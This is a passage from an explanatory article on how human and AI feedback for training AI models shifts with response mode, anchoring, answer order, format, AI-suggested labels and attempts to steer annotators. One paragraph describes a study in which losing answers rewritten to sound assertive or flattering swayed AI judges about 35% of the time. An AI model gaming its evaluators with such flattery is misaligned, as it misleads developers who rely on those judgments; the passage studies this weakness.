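The biggest discrepancies in these experiments involved prices or matched values, which AI developers rarely collect. The gap between choices and ratings is smaller and less consistent. AI answers also differ in many ways at once and don't come with a list of attributes. The points below are predictions from the older research, not findings about AI feedback.

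**Prominence.** A side-by-side choice should favor whichever quality annotators think most important, and should do so more than ratings do. Suppose that accuracy and warmth are the only qualities that matter and that accuracy matters more. These scores and weights are invented:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total when choosing (accuracy has 70% of the weight) | Total when rating (accuracy has 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
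| Answer A | 80 | 40 | 68 | 62 |
| Answer B | 60 | 70 | 63 | 64.5 |

People choose A but rate B higher. The order changes because the answers tie at a weight of 60%, which lies between the weights used in choosing and rating. Such reversals should be most common when two answers are close overall but have different strengths. If one answer is better in every way, changing the weights can't reverse the preference.

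The favored quality probably also varies by topic. It might be accuracy for a question about drug doses and warmth for a message about a bereavement. Guidelines that name a top priority are likely to strengthen the effect. Asking annotators to justify their choices is likely to strengthen it too, if people choose partly by what is easy to defend.

**Scale compatibility** should have a weak effect on most overall ratings, because qualities like clarity and tone have no natural units. It could matter more when the rating form gives those qualities a scale. If annotators score accuracy and clarity from 1 to 5 and then give an overall score on the same scale, accuracy and clarity should influence the overall score more than qualities the form leaves out, such as originality.

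People rating on a scale from 0 to 100 may also favor answers that state a high percentage of confidence. Slovic and colleagues suggest that such a scale resembles probability, which could explain why people in one earlier study favored the likely win even more strongly when rating than when choosing.

**Joint and separate evaluation.** Annotators should give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge from one answer, such as completeness, when they compare answers side by side. For example, one answer might list nine side effects of a medicine and have several typos, while another lists five and has none. An annotator who sees only one answer may not know how many side effects there should be, but can easily spot typos. The shorter answer should therefore do better in separate ratings, and the longer one side by side. Pharmacists already know what a complete list looks like, so their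 judgments should depend less on whether they see the answers together.

The side-by-side result is better if the longer answer wins because it mentions a dangerous side effect that the other leaves out, since users need that information. But if the longer answer wins only because it looks more thorough, raters are responding to a difference that most users would never notice.

Prominence and evaluability sometimes predict opposite results. In a message to a grieving friend, warmth may be the most important quality and easy to judge alone, while the number of practical suggestions is hard to judge without a comparison. Prominence then implies that the warmer message will do better in choices than in separate ratings, while Hsee's evaluability hypothesis implies that the message with more suggestions will.

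When separate ratings disagree with side-by-side choices, a developer can't tell whether the cause is the display (one answer or both) or the response mode (rating or choosing). Having annotators also rate both answers on the same screen would help. If those ratings differ from the separate ratings, that would point to the display, and if they differ from the choices, that would point to the response mode.

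## How often do ratings and choices disagree when people judge AI answers?

Developers often convert ratings into choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one and records the higher-rated answer as the chosen one. This works only if annotators would have chosen the answer they rated higher.

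*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings and choices directly and found that they disagreed about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements come from ties, and it's unclear how many of the rest come from the way the question was asked.

### Thirteen raters and thirteen choosers

Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that was weak even for 2023. Thirteen crowd workers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and picked one, or clicked "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. They then checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one the second group preferred.

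| | Choosers: tie | Choosers: answer 1 | Choosers: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raters: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| **Raters: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| **Raters: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| **Total** | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The nine cells fall into four groups:

| Result | Sum | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups favor the same answer | 13.1 + 14.2 | 27.3% |
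| Both groups call a tie | 13.3 | 13.3% |
| Only one group calls a tie | 12.4 + 15.1 + 8.2 + 9.3 | 45.0% |
| The groups favor opposite answers | 7.8 + 6.4 | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices agreed for 27.3 + 13.3 = 40.6% of pairs and disagreed for the reported 59.4%. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, one group called a tie and the other didn't. These judgments hardly contradict each other, since people can give two answers the same rating while slightly preferring one. The number of ties also depends partly on the forms. About 80% of answers were rated 5, 6 or 7. If those three ratings were equally common and assigned at random, two answers rated in that range would tie a third of the time. The choosers were instructed to avoid ties.

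The two groups favored the same answer in 27.3% of all pairs and opposite answers, a strict reversal, in 14.2%. Both groups therefore had a favorite in 41.5% of pairs, and about 34% of those (14.2 / 41.5) were reversals, compared with the 50% expected if the groups had chosen at random.

However, 40.6% agreement is also poor. If ratings and choices had nothing to do with each other, the totals in the table would still produce some matches:

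(0.408 × 0.309) + (0.291 × 0.320) + (0.300 × 0.371) = 0.330

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance agreement that the judgments achieve, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330), or about 0.11. The disagreement looks smaller when ties are left out, but the ratings still predict the choices poorly.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings and choices from GPT-3.5, on 42,000 pairs, and found 58% disagreement. (Their introduction swaps the human and GPT-3.5 figures.) Kappa is even lower, at about 0.06. But GPT-3.5 had no tie option when choosing. Instead, the researchers asked it about each pair twice, reversing the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if its pick changed. They recorded ties for 47% of pairs, and these show sensitivity to order more than a judgment that the answers were equal.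 GPT-4 did only slightly better in a small check, with 50% disagreement.

### Why the gap may not come from the response mode

Raters saw the answers one at a time, and a different group of people chose between answers shown side by side. Any part of the 60% disagreement could therefore come from differences in taste, the display, the response mode or random error.

Random error alone could produce the reversals. If the way of asking had no effect and each group independently favored the better answer 78% of the time, the two groups would favor opposite answers in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 34%, of pairs, which is the rate in the human data.

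To rule out noise as the explanation, the researchers would have needed to collect both the ratings and the choices twice. If two rounds of ratings reversed each other in 10% of pairs, and two rounds of choices did too, a 34% reversal rate between ratings and choices would suggest a systematic difference between the two methods. If two rounds of ratings already reversed each other in 34% of pairs, noise in the ratings might explain all of the disagreement. Repeating only the choices wouldn't be enough, because the noise could be in the ratings.

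The paper does include a rough substitute. For the choices, the researchers compared a fourth person's answer with the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way, with full credit for 40.6% of pairs and half credit for 45.0%, gives 63.1%. By this measure, the raters agreed with the choosers about as well as one chooser agreed with the others.

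The response mode could still matter. Three people's combined judgment should be steadier than one person's, so two panels of choosers would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time, and the response mode could explain the difference. But the 60% doesn't measure the size of that effect.

An appendix gives more reason to doubt that the 60% disagreement is specific to choosing. Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both answers side by side, on the same scale as before. These ratings disagreed with the one-at-a-time ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. They may be right, but a second round of one-at-a-time ratings might have disagreed with the first just as often.

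The reversed pairs were closer in quality, as expected if reversals come from noise or from the prominence effect. Among pairs where both the ratings and the choice favored one answer, the average rating gap was 1.28 points when they favored different answers and 1.58 when they favored the same one. Those gaps are similar enough that a developer who converts ratings to choices can't avoid reversals just by requiring a one-point difference.

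Annotators' explanations hint at why ratings and choices disagree. In one task, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, and both of its attempts broke the rules. Two of the three people who chose between them preferred the longer attempt, one of them because the other was "kind of boring". Separate raters gave the longer attempt a 2 and the shorter one a 4, mostly citing the broken rules, so here the raters were stricter about the instructions. Bansal and colleagues describe an opposite case in their abstract, where people rate denser answers higher but choose accurate ones. These few examples can't show which pattern is typical.

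### Each test favors its own kind of training

The stronger evidence for a systematic difference comes from reward models trained on each kind of feedback. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected one. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using either ratings or choices. The table shows the increase in win rate, in percentage points, over an unselected Alpaca answer.

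| Reward model trained on | Gain when people choose | Gain when people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on choices looks twice as good as training on ratings when people judge the resulting answers by choosing between them, but slightly worse when they judge by rating. If the labels differed only in random error, the reward model trained on the noisier labels should do worse on both tests.

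The human results don't quite establish that pattern. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point difference under ratings could easily be chance. The 5.9-point difference under choices is less likely to be. The safest reading is that training on choices gave a clear advantage when people chose between answers, and that this advantage disappeared when they rated them.

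Ratings produce more ties, and a tie counts as half a win, which pulls all win rates toward 50%. Ties might explain some of the drop in the gain from choice training, but probably not all of it, because the gain from rating training hardly changed (5.3 and 5.0).

With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, each kind of training did do better when tested with the same kind of feedback. Training on ratings beat training on choices by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, but lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5 chose between them. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings to choices and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the loss function didn't cause it. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model could have learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in rating or choosing and done better on the matching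 test because of them.

The lesson for developers is to test with a kind of judgment that didn't supply the training labels. A developer who used only choices for both training and testing would have reported a gain of 11.2 points and missed the smaller gain of 4.3 points measured by ratings. Users normally read one answer at a time, which is some reason to take the smaller number seriously.

### Later comparisons

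Later studies use better models or the same annotators in both modes, but each also changes something else about the design.

In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference data, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference, which suggests far more agreement than a kappa of 0.11. But the same people gave both judgments in one session, with both answers in front of them, so they could easily keep their preference consistent with the ratings they had just given. The researchers also averaged the three closest judgments. The 0.90 is therefore closer to a ceiling on agreement than to an estimate of how well ratings and choices would agree if people made them separately.

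Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the figure was 67% ((12.4 + 15.1) / 40.8). Treating equal ratings as "no preference" therefore seems to discard real distinctions, although some of the 67% is probably noise.

The most informative design comes from research on machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each machine translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two. In the first two methods, the number and severity of the errors determined a translation's score. The design can therefore change the display (one translation or two) separately from the response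 mode (marking errors or choosing).

| Methods compared | What changes | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors singly and side by side | Display | 0.635 |
| Marking errors and choosing, both side by side | Response mode | 0.628 |
| Marking errors singly and choosing side by side | Both | 0.554 |

Changing both lowers agreement the most, as expected if each has its own effect. But noise could produce the same pattern. Translators agreed with each other most when they marked errors side by side, and any comparison that includes the most reliable method will tend to show higher agreement. Song and colleagues didn't repeat any method, so we can't separate these explanations. They also collected the single-translation judgments a year before the others.

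Separate error scores tied in about 7% of pairs, and choices tied in 16% to 19%. In Bansal and colleagues' study, by contrast, ratings tied more often than choices. Error scores can take many values, whereas most of that study's 1–7 ratings fell on three values. The number of ties therefore depends heavily on how fine the scale is, and so does any disagreement rate that counts ties.

The disagreements also mattered less when Song and colleagues averaged over many translations to compare whole systems. All three methods agreed on which system was better in each of five Chinese–English pairs. They disagreed on one English–German pair, where the choice result was not statistically significant. A company deciding which of two systems to release may therefore get the same answer whichever method it uses, but a reward model trained on individual pairs still receives conflicting labels.

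### Are people simply better at comparing?

Recent evidence is mixed on whether people are more reliable when they compare than when they rate directly, though many researchers treat the question as settled. *Comparative Separation* (2026), for example, credits the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote in the 1920s, with establishing that comparing is more reliable.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three quality levels by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision and completeness. On 30 tasks, 51 practicing lawyers judged the work, scoring each document against an expert's rubric on some tasks and comparing documents in pairs on others. Lawyers favored the document with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric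 scores favored it 54.2% of the time. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 minutes for rubric scoring.

But the better documents were usually longer. The researchers brought lawyers back for 300 comparisons in which the weaker document had been regenerated to reverse the length difference. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Applying that estimate to the overall result would leave about a third of the 16.9 points above chance, or a success rate near 56%, barely above the rubrics' rate. This is a severe correction, because legal work can be longer for good reasons, such as covering more exceptions, and rubric scores may depend on length too.

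There are two other reasons for caution. Yang and colleagues checked that the quality levels were distinguishable partly by having GPT-5.4 compare documents in pairs, which may have tilted the test toward comparison. They also used a rubric rather than an overall rating, and documents of different quality received equal scores on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, so a better rubric might have narrowed the gap.

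Agreement between annotators supports comparison less strongly. In Song and colleagues' study, agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.22 and 0.23 for the two language pairs when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, and 0.24 for both when they chose the better of two. Marking errors in two translations side by side raised agreement to 0.25 and 0.36. Seeing both translations seems to have helped most when the translators also had to find specific errors. The gain from comparing was clearer in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where five experts both rated and compared the same paintings. Rankings from the two halves of the expert group correlated at 0.84 when based on comparisons and 0.76 when based on ratings.

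Judges can also agree because they favor the same irrelevant feature. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models as judges. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately.

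Separate scores could resist such tricks only because a crude scale misses small differences of every kind. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this objection using prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check. When they made an answer that broke the instructions sound assertive, the judges' comparisons became much worse at picking out the answer that followed them, while their separate scores stayed accurate. However, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that AI judges' comparisons matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, against 63% to 69% for separate scores. These results are about AI judges, and people may be harder to distract.

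Together, the studies suggest that comparing answers makes judges more sensitive to differences, and usually faster. This sensitivity makes them more accurate only if the differences they notice matter.

### What each kind of judgment can tell a developer

A choice is quick and doesn't require annotators to share a scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that one person's thumbs-up can mean something different from another's. But ratings require fewer judgments when there are many answers. Five ratings put five answers in order, while comparing every pair takes ten choices. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for GPT-3.5's ratings and $600 for its choices, partly because they showed it each pair in both orders. Ranking all five answers at once also gives an order for every pair, though ranking becomes harder as the list grows.

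Graded preferences, such as "much better", record how strong a preference is with little extra effort. How much this helps is disputed. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzed Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data and found that binary choices carried most of the information needed to recover annotators' combined preference, and that scores added only a little. But the goal of the analysis was to recover a preference, which is what a choice records, so it provides less evidence about whether scores help with other goals.

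One such goal is deciding which improvements matter most. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly nicer wording on two others. B wins two of the three choices, although A is the better model. Whitfill and Slocum prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that no training method using only choices between answers to the same prompt can always find the best model, because those choices don't show how much better each winning answer is.

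Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't solve this. Comparing answers to different prompts doesn't either, at least as Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) did it in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. Their annotators judged which answer served its own prompt better, so an excellent poem could beat a mediocre answer about chest pain even though no one judged which prompt mattered more.

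Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The annotators reported that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. That test used the same kind of judgment as the first model's training, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues identified. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers. This result is more convincing because a test based on comparisons favors the model trained on choices.

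Their method still needs to be checked against separate annotators' choices, because nobody actually paid and some of the largest reversals in the gambling experiments occurred when people named prices. Annotators who name an amount may give extra weight to parts of an answer with an obvious cash value, such as a tax saving, just as the students gave extra weight to the prize.

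## How much do starting points, order and wording change the answers?

Even when the response mode stays the same, answers can shift with details such as where a slider starts or which answer comes first. Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or earlier item on a later judgment. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the classic explanation, insufficient adjustment, in which people start from a number in front of them, move toward the answer they think is right, and stop too soon.

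### How interviews create anchors

Few clients can name an exact trade-off unaided, so analysts often search for it step by step. To find the rent that makes the near flat as good as the far one, the analyst might start at £1,400 and lower the figure until the renter calls the flats equal. If any rent between £1,180 and £1,300 makes the flats feel about equal to her, she will stop at £1,300 when the analyst starts high and at £1,180 when the analyst starts low.

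| Search | Her answer | Implied weight on rent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down from £1,400 | £1,300 | 0.57 | Middle flat, 64.3 to 57.1 |
| Up from £1,000 | £1,180 | 0.69 | Far flat, 69.0 to 67.2 |

A common remedy is a counter-anchor, a second search that starts from the opposite side. Here the two answers average £1,240, which matches the figure implied by her swing weights. Real errors won't cancel this exactly, but the gap between the answers still shows how unsure she is.

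A simple model of an anchored rating is

rating = (1 − k) × considered rating + k × anchor

where k is the fraction of the distance that the person fails to cover. Suppose k is 0.2 and two AI answers deserve 70 and 60. If the slider starts at 50 for both, they get 66 and 58, so the gap shrinks but the order survives. If the anchors are 30 for the better answer and 90 for the worse one, the ratings become 62 and 66, and the order flips. Developers should therefore worry most about anchors that differ from one answer to the next.

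### Sliders and earlier items

The PRISM team hid the numbers on its 1–100 slider to avoid anchoring. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, did the same when they compared judgments of text and speech. The handle still has a starting position, which they didn't vary, so their data can't show how much it matters. A developer could find out by starting half the sliders at 25 and half at 75. If the two groups' average ratings differed by 5 points, k would be 5/50, or 10%.

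An item can shift the rating of the next one toward its own rating or away from it. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports one annotator's impression that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they were inclined to score the next ones as less subjective. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) measured the effect of order and found that people rated utterances as more positive, on average, in their original order than in random order. But the original order also gives raters real information about what the speaker meant.

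Neither source estimates these effects for AI answers. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in ratings over 20 trials, but individual items could still have raised or lowered the ratings that followed them without changing the average. If several people rate each answer, randomizing the order separately for each person should mostly cancel these effects, because the answer will follow different items each time. With only one rating per answer, randomizing just turns the bias into random error.

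Another remedy is to show annotators the full range of quality before they begin, so that the first few items don't set their standard. In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) tested a related idea on consumer choices. They told some students what features a product might have, such as a hotel pool anywhere from small to enormous, without describing the actual options. Then they tried to sway all the students' choices with irrelevant details. In one study, the page showed pictures of either dollar bills or clouds, to make students think of price or comfort.

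| Irrelevant detail | Choice measured | Without prior exposure | With prior exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of dollar bills or clouds | Cheaper backpack | 46.7% or 11.1% | 7.1% or 28.6% |
| Asked which booking to keep or to cancel | More moderate destination | 64.2% or 44.1% | 63.6% or 60.4% |
| An inferior third hotel, present or absent | Hotel that clearly beats it | 79.2% or 55.2% | 75.0% or 82.1% |
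| The same, but students listed possible features themselves | Hotel that clearly beats it | 76.4% or 56.3% | 60.8% or 58.1% |

Carlson and Bond conclude that prior exposure protects people from irrelevant context. The booking study supports this conclusion well. In the backpack study, though, the difference reversed instead of disappearing, and each group had only about 17 students. In the first hotel study, exposure raised the hotel's share from 55.2% to 82.1% even when no inferior option was present, so it may have shifted people's answers as well as making them more stable. The students who wrote their own lists provide the clearest result, because their choices became stable without shifting much.

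None of these studies tested a numerical anchor, so applying their findings to annotation is an inference. A developer who does so should be careful with scored examples, since the scores could become anchors. Asking annotators to list what very good and very bad answers contain would avoid this problem.

### Which answer comes first

When people see two answers side by side, position seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues found a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions in HelpSteer2-Preference, which may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the answers in one position. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used randomized positions, AI judges favored the second answer, but people chose it almost exactly half the time.

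*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order of the answers swapped. On average, people's judgments were consistent more than 90% of the time. Even if every inconsistent judgment came from favoring one position, the answer shown there would win only about 55% of comparisons.

The effect is clearer when people get answers one after the other. Broukhim and colleagues found that the second answer scored about 2.6 points higher on their 100-point scale, whether people read or listened. That difference could easily decide a close comparison but would rarely reverse a strong preference, since readers who declared a winner had typically rated it 34 points above the loser.

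Randomizing the order keeps such an effect from favoring particular answers. Suppose A should score 0.2 below B in a Bradley-Terry model, but coming second adds 0.5 to an answer's score. If A always comes second, the model puts A 0.3 above B. If A comes second half the time, the model puts A 0.19 below B, close to the true gap of 0.2. Order still affects the individual labels, which matters when a developer collects only one per pair.

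The order of questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites research in which people labeled 40.0% of tweets offensive when a question about hate speech appeared on the same screen, but 33.8% in another arrangement.

### Reading an answer or hearing it

Broukhim and colleagues mainly tested whether people prefer the same answers when they hear them as when they read them. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers, and converted the answers to speech. Of the 94 people who passed an attention check, about half read the answers and half listened. Each person judged up to 20 pairs, rating both answers in a pair before choosing a winner or declaring a tie. Roughly nine people in each group rated each answer.

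The readers' and the listeners' average ratings favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what you'd expect by chance.

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one person's rating (1 is perfect) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the group average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Median rating gap when someone declared a winner | 34 points | 20 points |
| Increase in rating for a standard increase in length | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |

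Part of this apparently large failure of procedure invariance is probably noise. Nobody measured that noise by repeating the judgments in the same format, and the same is true of Bansal and colleagues' comparison of ratings and choices. The reliability figures can't replace a repeat, because they describe ratings of single answers, and two answers to the same prompt may be so close that their ranking is unstable.

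A different analysis gives better evidence of a real effect. Broukhim and colleagues modeled the rating gap within each pair and found that the effect of speech varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. It typically varied by about 13 points in either direction. Results for speech and text also differed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

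Because listeners' ratings have smaller gaps, a developer who converts ratings to choices and counts a gap below 25 points as a tie will lose more of listeners' real preferences than of readers'. In a follow-up, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of the difference between text and speech, after adjustment for how people used the scale.

Neither reading nor listening is a neutral format for collecting judgments. Someone building a voice assistant has good reason to prefer listeners' judgments, since its users will listen. It would be a mistake to reuse readers' labels and assume that they carry over.

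### Labels an AI has already filled in

AI suggestions have the largest measured effect of any anchor discussed here. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 quotes from conversations about vaccines and community health. Five people labeled each quote, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4.

Workers who hadn't seen GPT-4's labels chose 40% of them by majority vote. When workers saw the labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. So people accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the labels they would otherwise have left out. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent this.

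The suggestions also made the data look better. All five workers applied 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and 38% when the page had already highlighted them. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unwanted labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, but only because the workers' labels had moved toward those of the model they were supposed to check. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19.

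Workers became more confident but no faster. Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key, so they couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had anchored the workers or helped them notice themes they had missed. They also studied theme labels, not preferences between AI answers. Still, a developer who shows annotators an AI judge's pick can't treat their agreement with it as independent confirmation.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers: 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. Everyone saw the AI's figures, so the experiment can't measure how much seeing them changed people's answers overall.

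People also flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the correct value. A preference form that requires an explanation only from annotators who override the AI would probably raise agreement with the AI for the same reason. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference later, which is some evidence against a lasting first impression.

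The simplest protection is to collect the annotator's judgment before revealing the AI's. If AI suggestions are needed to save money, a random sample of judgments made without them will show how much the suggestions change the results.

### Changing people to suit the model

Some researchers influence annotators on purpose. Reward learning needs a preference model, a rule connecting what people value to what they choose, but people's choices may not follow the rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's choices to fit the model, rather than taking the usual approach of looking for a better model.

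They used a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rewards, then compared short clips of driving. Two rules can disagree about which clip is better:

- **Partial return** adds up the points earned during the clip.
- **Regret** measures how far the clip's decisions fall short of the best ones available.

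Suppose two clips each show three moves. Clip A collects the only coin but ends six moves from the destination, while clip B skips the coin and ends two moves away. Partial return favors A because it has −2 points and B has −3. But regret favors B because it can finish with up to 45 points, while A can finish with at most 42.

The researchers tried to influence people's choices in three ways. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of these and choose by it, or changed only the wording of the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

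They also repeated the training with a new game at the end, and repeated the rewording in a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. This randomness let them separate regret from a third rule, change in expected return, which also counts where the vehicle happens to end up.

| Intervention | Rule encouraged | People (influenced / control) | Choices matching the rule (control → influenced) | Learned reward |
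|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
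| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

Only the gains above six points were statistically significant. To judge the learned reward, the researchers trained it on many subsets of the choices and counted how often it produced near-optimal driving. They compared the resulting curves by eye, without a significance test.

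Displaying the quantities worked, but it isn't practical because the developer would already have to know the reward they want to learn. Training and rewording are practical, but the evidence for them is weaker. The statistical tests treat choices as independent, even though about 500 of them came from 10 people. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor comprehension or inattention, and the exclusion rates differed between groups. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

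The trained groups were also asked a different final question. Those trained on partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred. Some of the 22-point gain may therefore show only that people can compare scores when asked to.

Rewording had unpredictable effects. In the tunnel game, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved choices significantly toward regret, although the wording was meant to encourage the expected-return rule.

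These rules differ mainly when behavior spans many steps and are largely the same for a single chatbot answer, so the experiments matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

### When influence counts as debiasing

A closer match between choices and the algorithm's rule doesn't mean that the choices reflect people's values better. The partial-return training raised the match from 53.7% to 75.5%, yet the learned reward got worse. People had followed the rule well, but the rule couldn't recover the reward from those clips because most had the same number of moves. Adding 10 points to every move would leave comparisons between them unchanged, but a vehicle that earns points for each move can score more by never arriving. The results improved after 50 artificial comparisons were added in which one clip reached the destination early.

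Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. The untrained control group had also matched regret more often than partial return. Training on regret seems to have helped people apply a standard they mostly accepted, which could reasonably be called debiasing. Training on partial return was closer to fitting people to the algorithm, because it made them apply a standard they often rejected.

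People's beliefs about a system can also change their answers. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people a video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to compare faster and more cautious driving. The 46 people who saw the crashes favored caution more than the 46 who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

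Dandekar and colleagues call this calibration if the video is representative of how the car drives, and manipulation if someone picks clips to steer the labels. That is a good test for information, but it doesn't cover training people to follow a rule, which can be done without false claims. For such training, developers should ask whether annotators still endorse the rule when they are free to reject it, and whether the learned reward does better on a test that doesn't assume the rule.

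The driving game allowed such a test because the researchers had set the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward for chatbot answers, so if a reward model predicts annotators' choices better after the annotators are trained, they could be judging more clearly or just doing as they were told. Asking untrained people to compare the resulting chatbots would help distinguish the two.

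## Do importance weights follow how much the options differ?

Some developers score an answer on several attributes, such as correctness and style, then add up the scores using a weight for each attribute. People are bad at supplying these weights because they fail to adjust them to how much the options differ, a failure called range insensitivity.

### What a weight measures

In a weighted sum like the renter's, V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, each v scores the options on one attribute, from 0 for the worst available to 100 for the best. Each weight is the value of going from that worst to that best, so we can't interpret it without knowing what the worst and best are.

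Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes helping two UN agencies rank seven categories of dry food by their impact, so that regulators could decide which to examine first. Seeds scored 0 on burden of disease, although outbreaks linked to them had caused the loss of about 18 years of healthy life. Dried protein products scored 100, with a loss of 136 years. The weight on disease therefore covered a difference of 118 years. If the group had added a food with a loss of 300 years, the same 0–100 scale would have covered 282 years, and disease would have needed about 2.4 times as much weight relative to the other criteria.

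If each extra point on an attribute is worth the same, the rule is

weight = (worth of one point × range) / (sum of the same product over all attributes)

Suppose an annotator thinks one point of correctness is worth two points of style.

| | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of one point | 2 | 1 |
| Range in a varied set of answers | 100 | 100 |
| Correct weight | 200/300 = 2/3 | 100/300 = 1/3 |
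| Range when all the answers are about equally correct | 10 | 100 |
| Correct weight | 20/120 = 1/6 | 100/120 = 5/6 |

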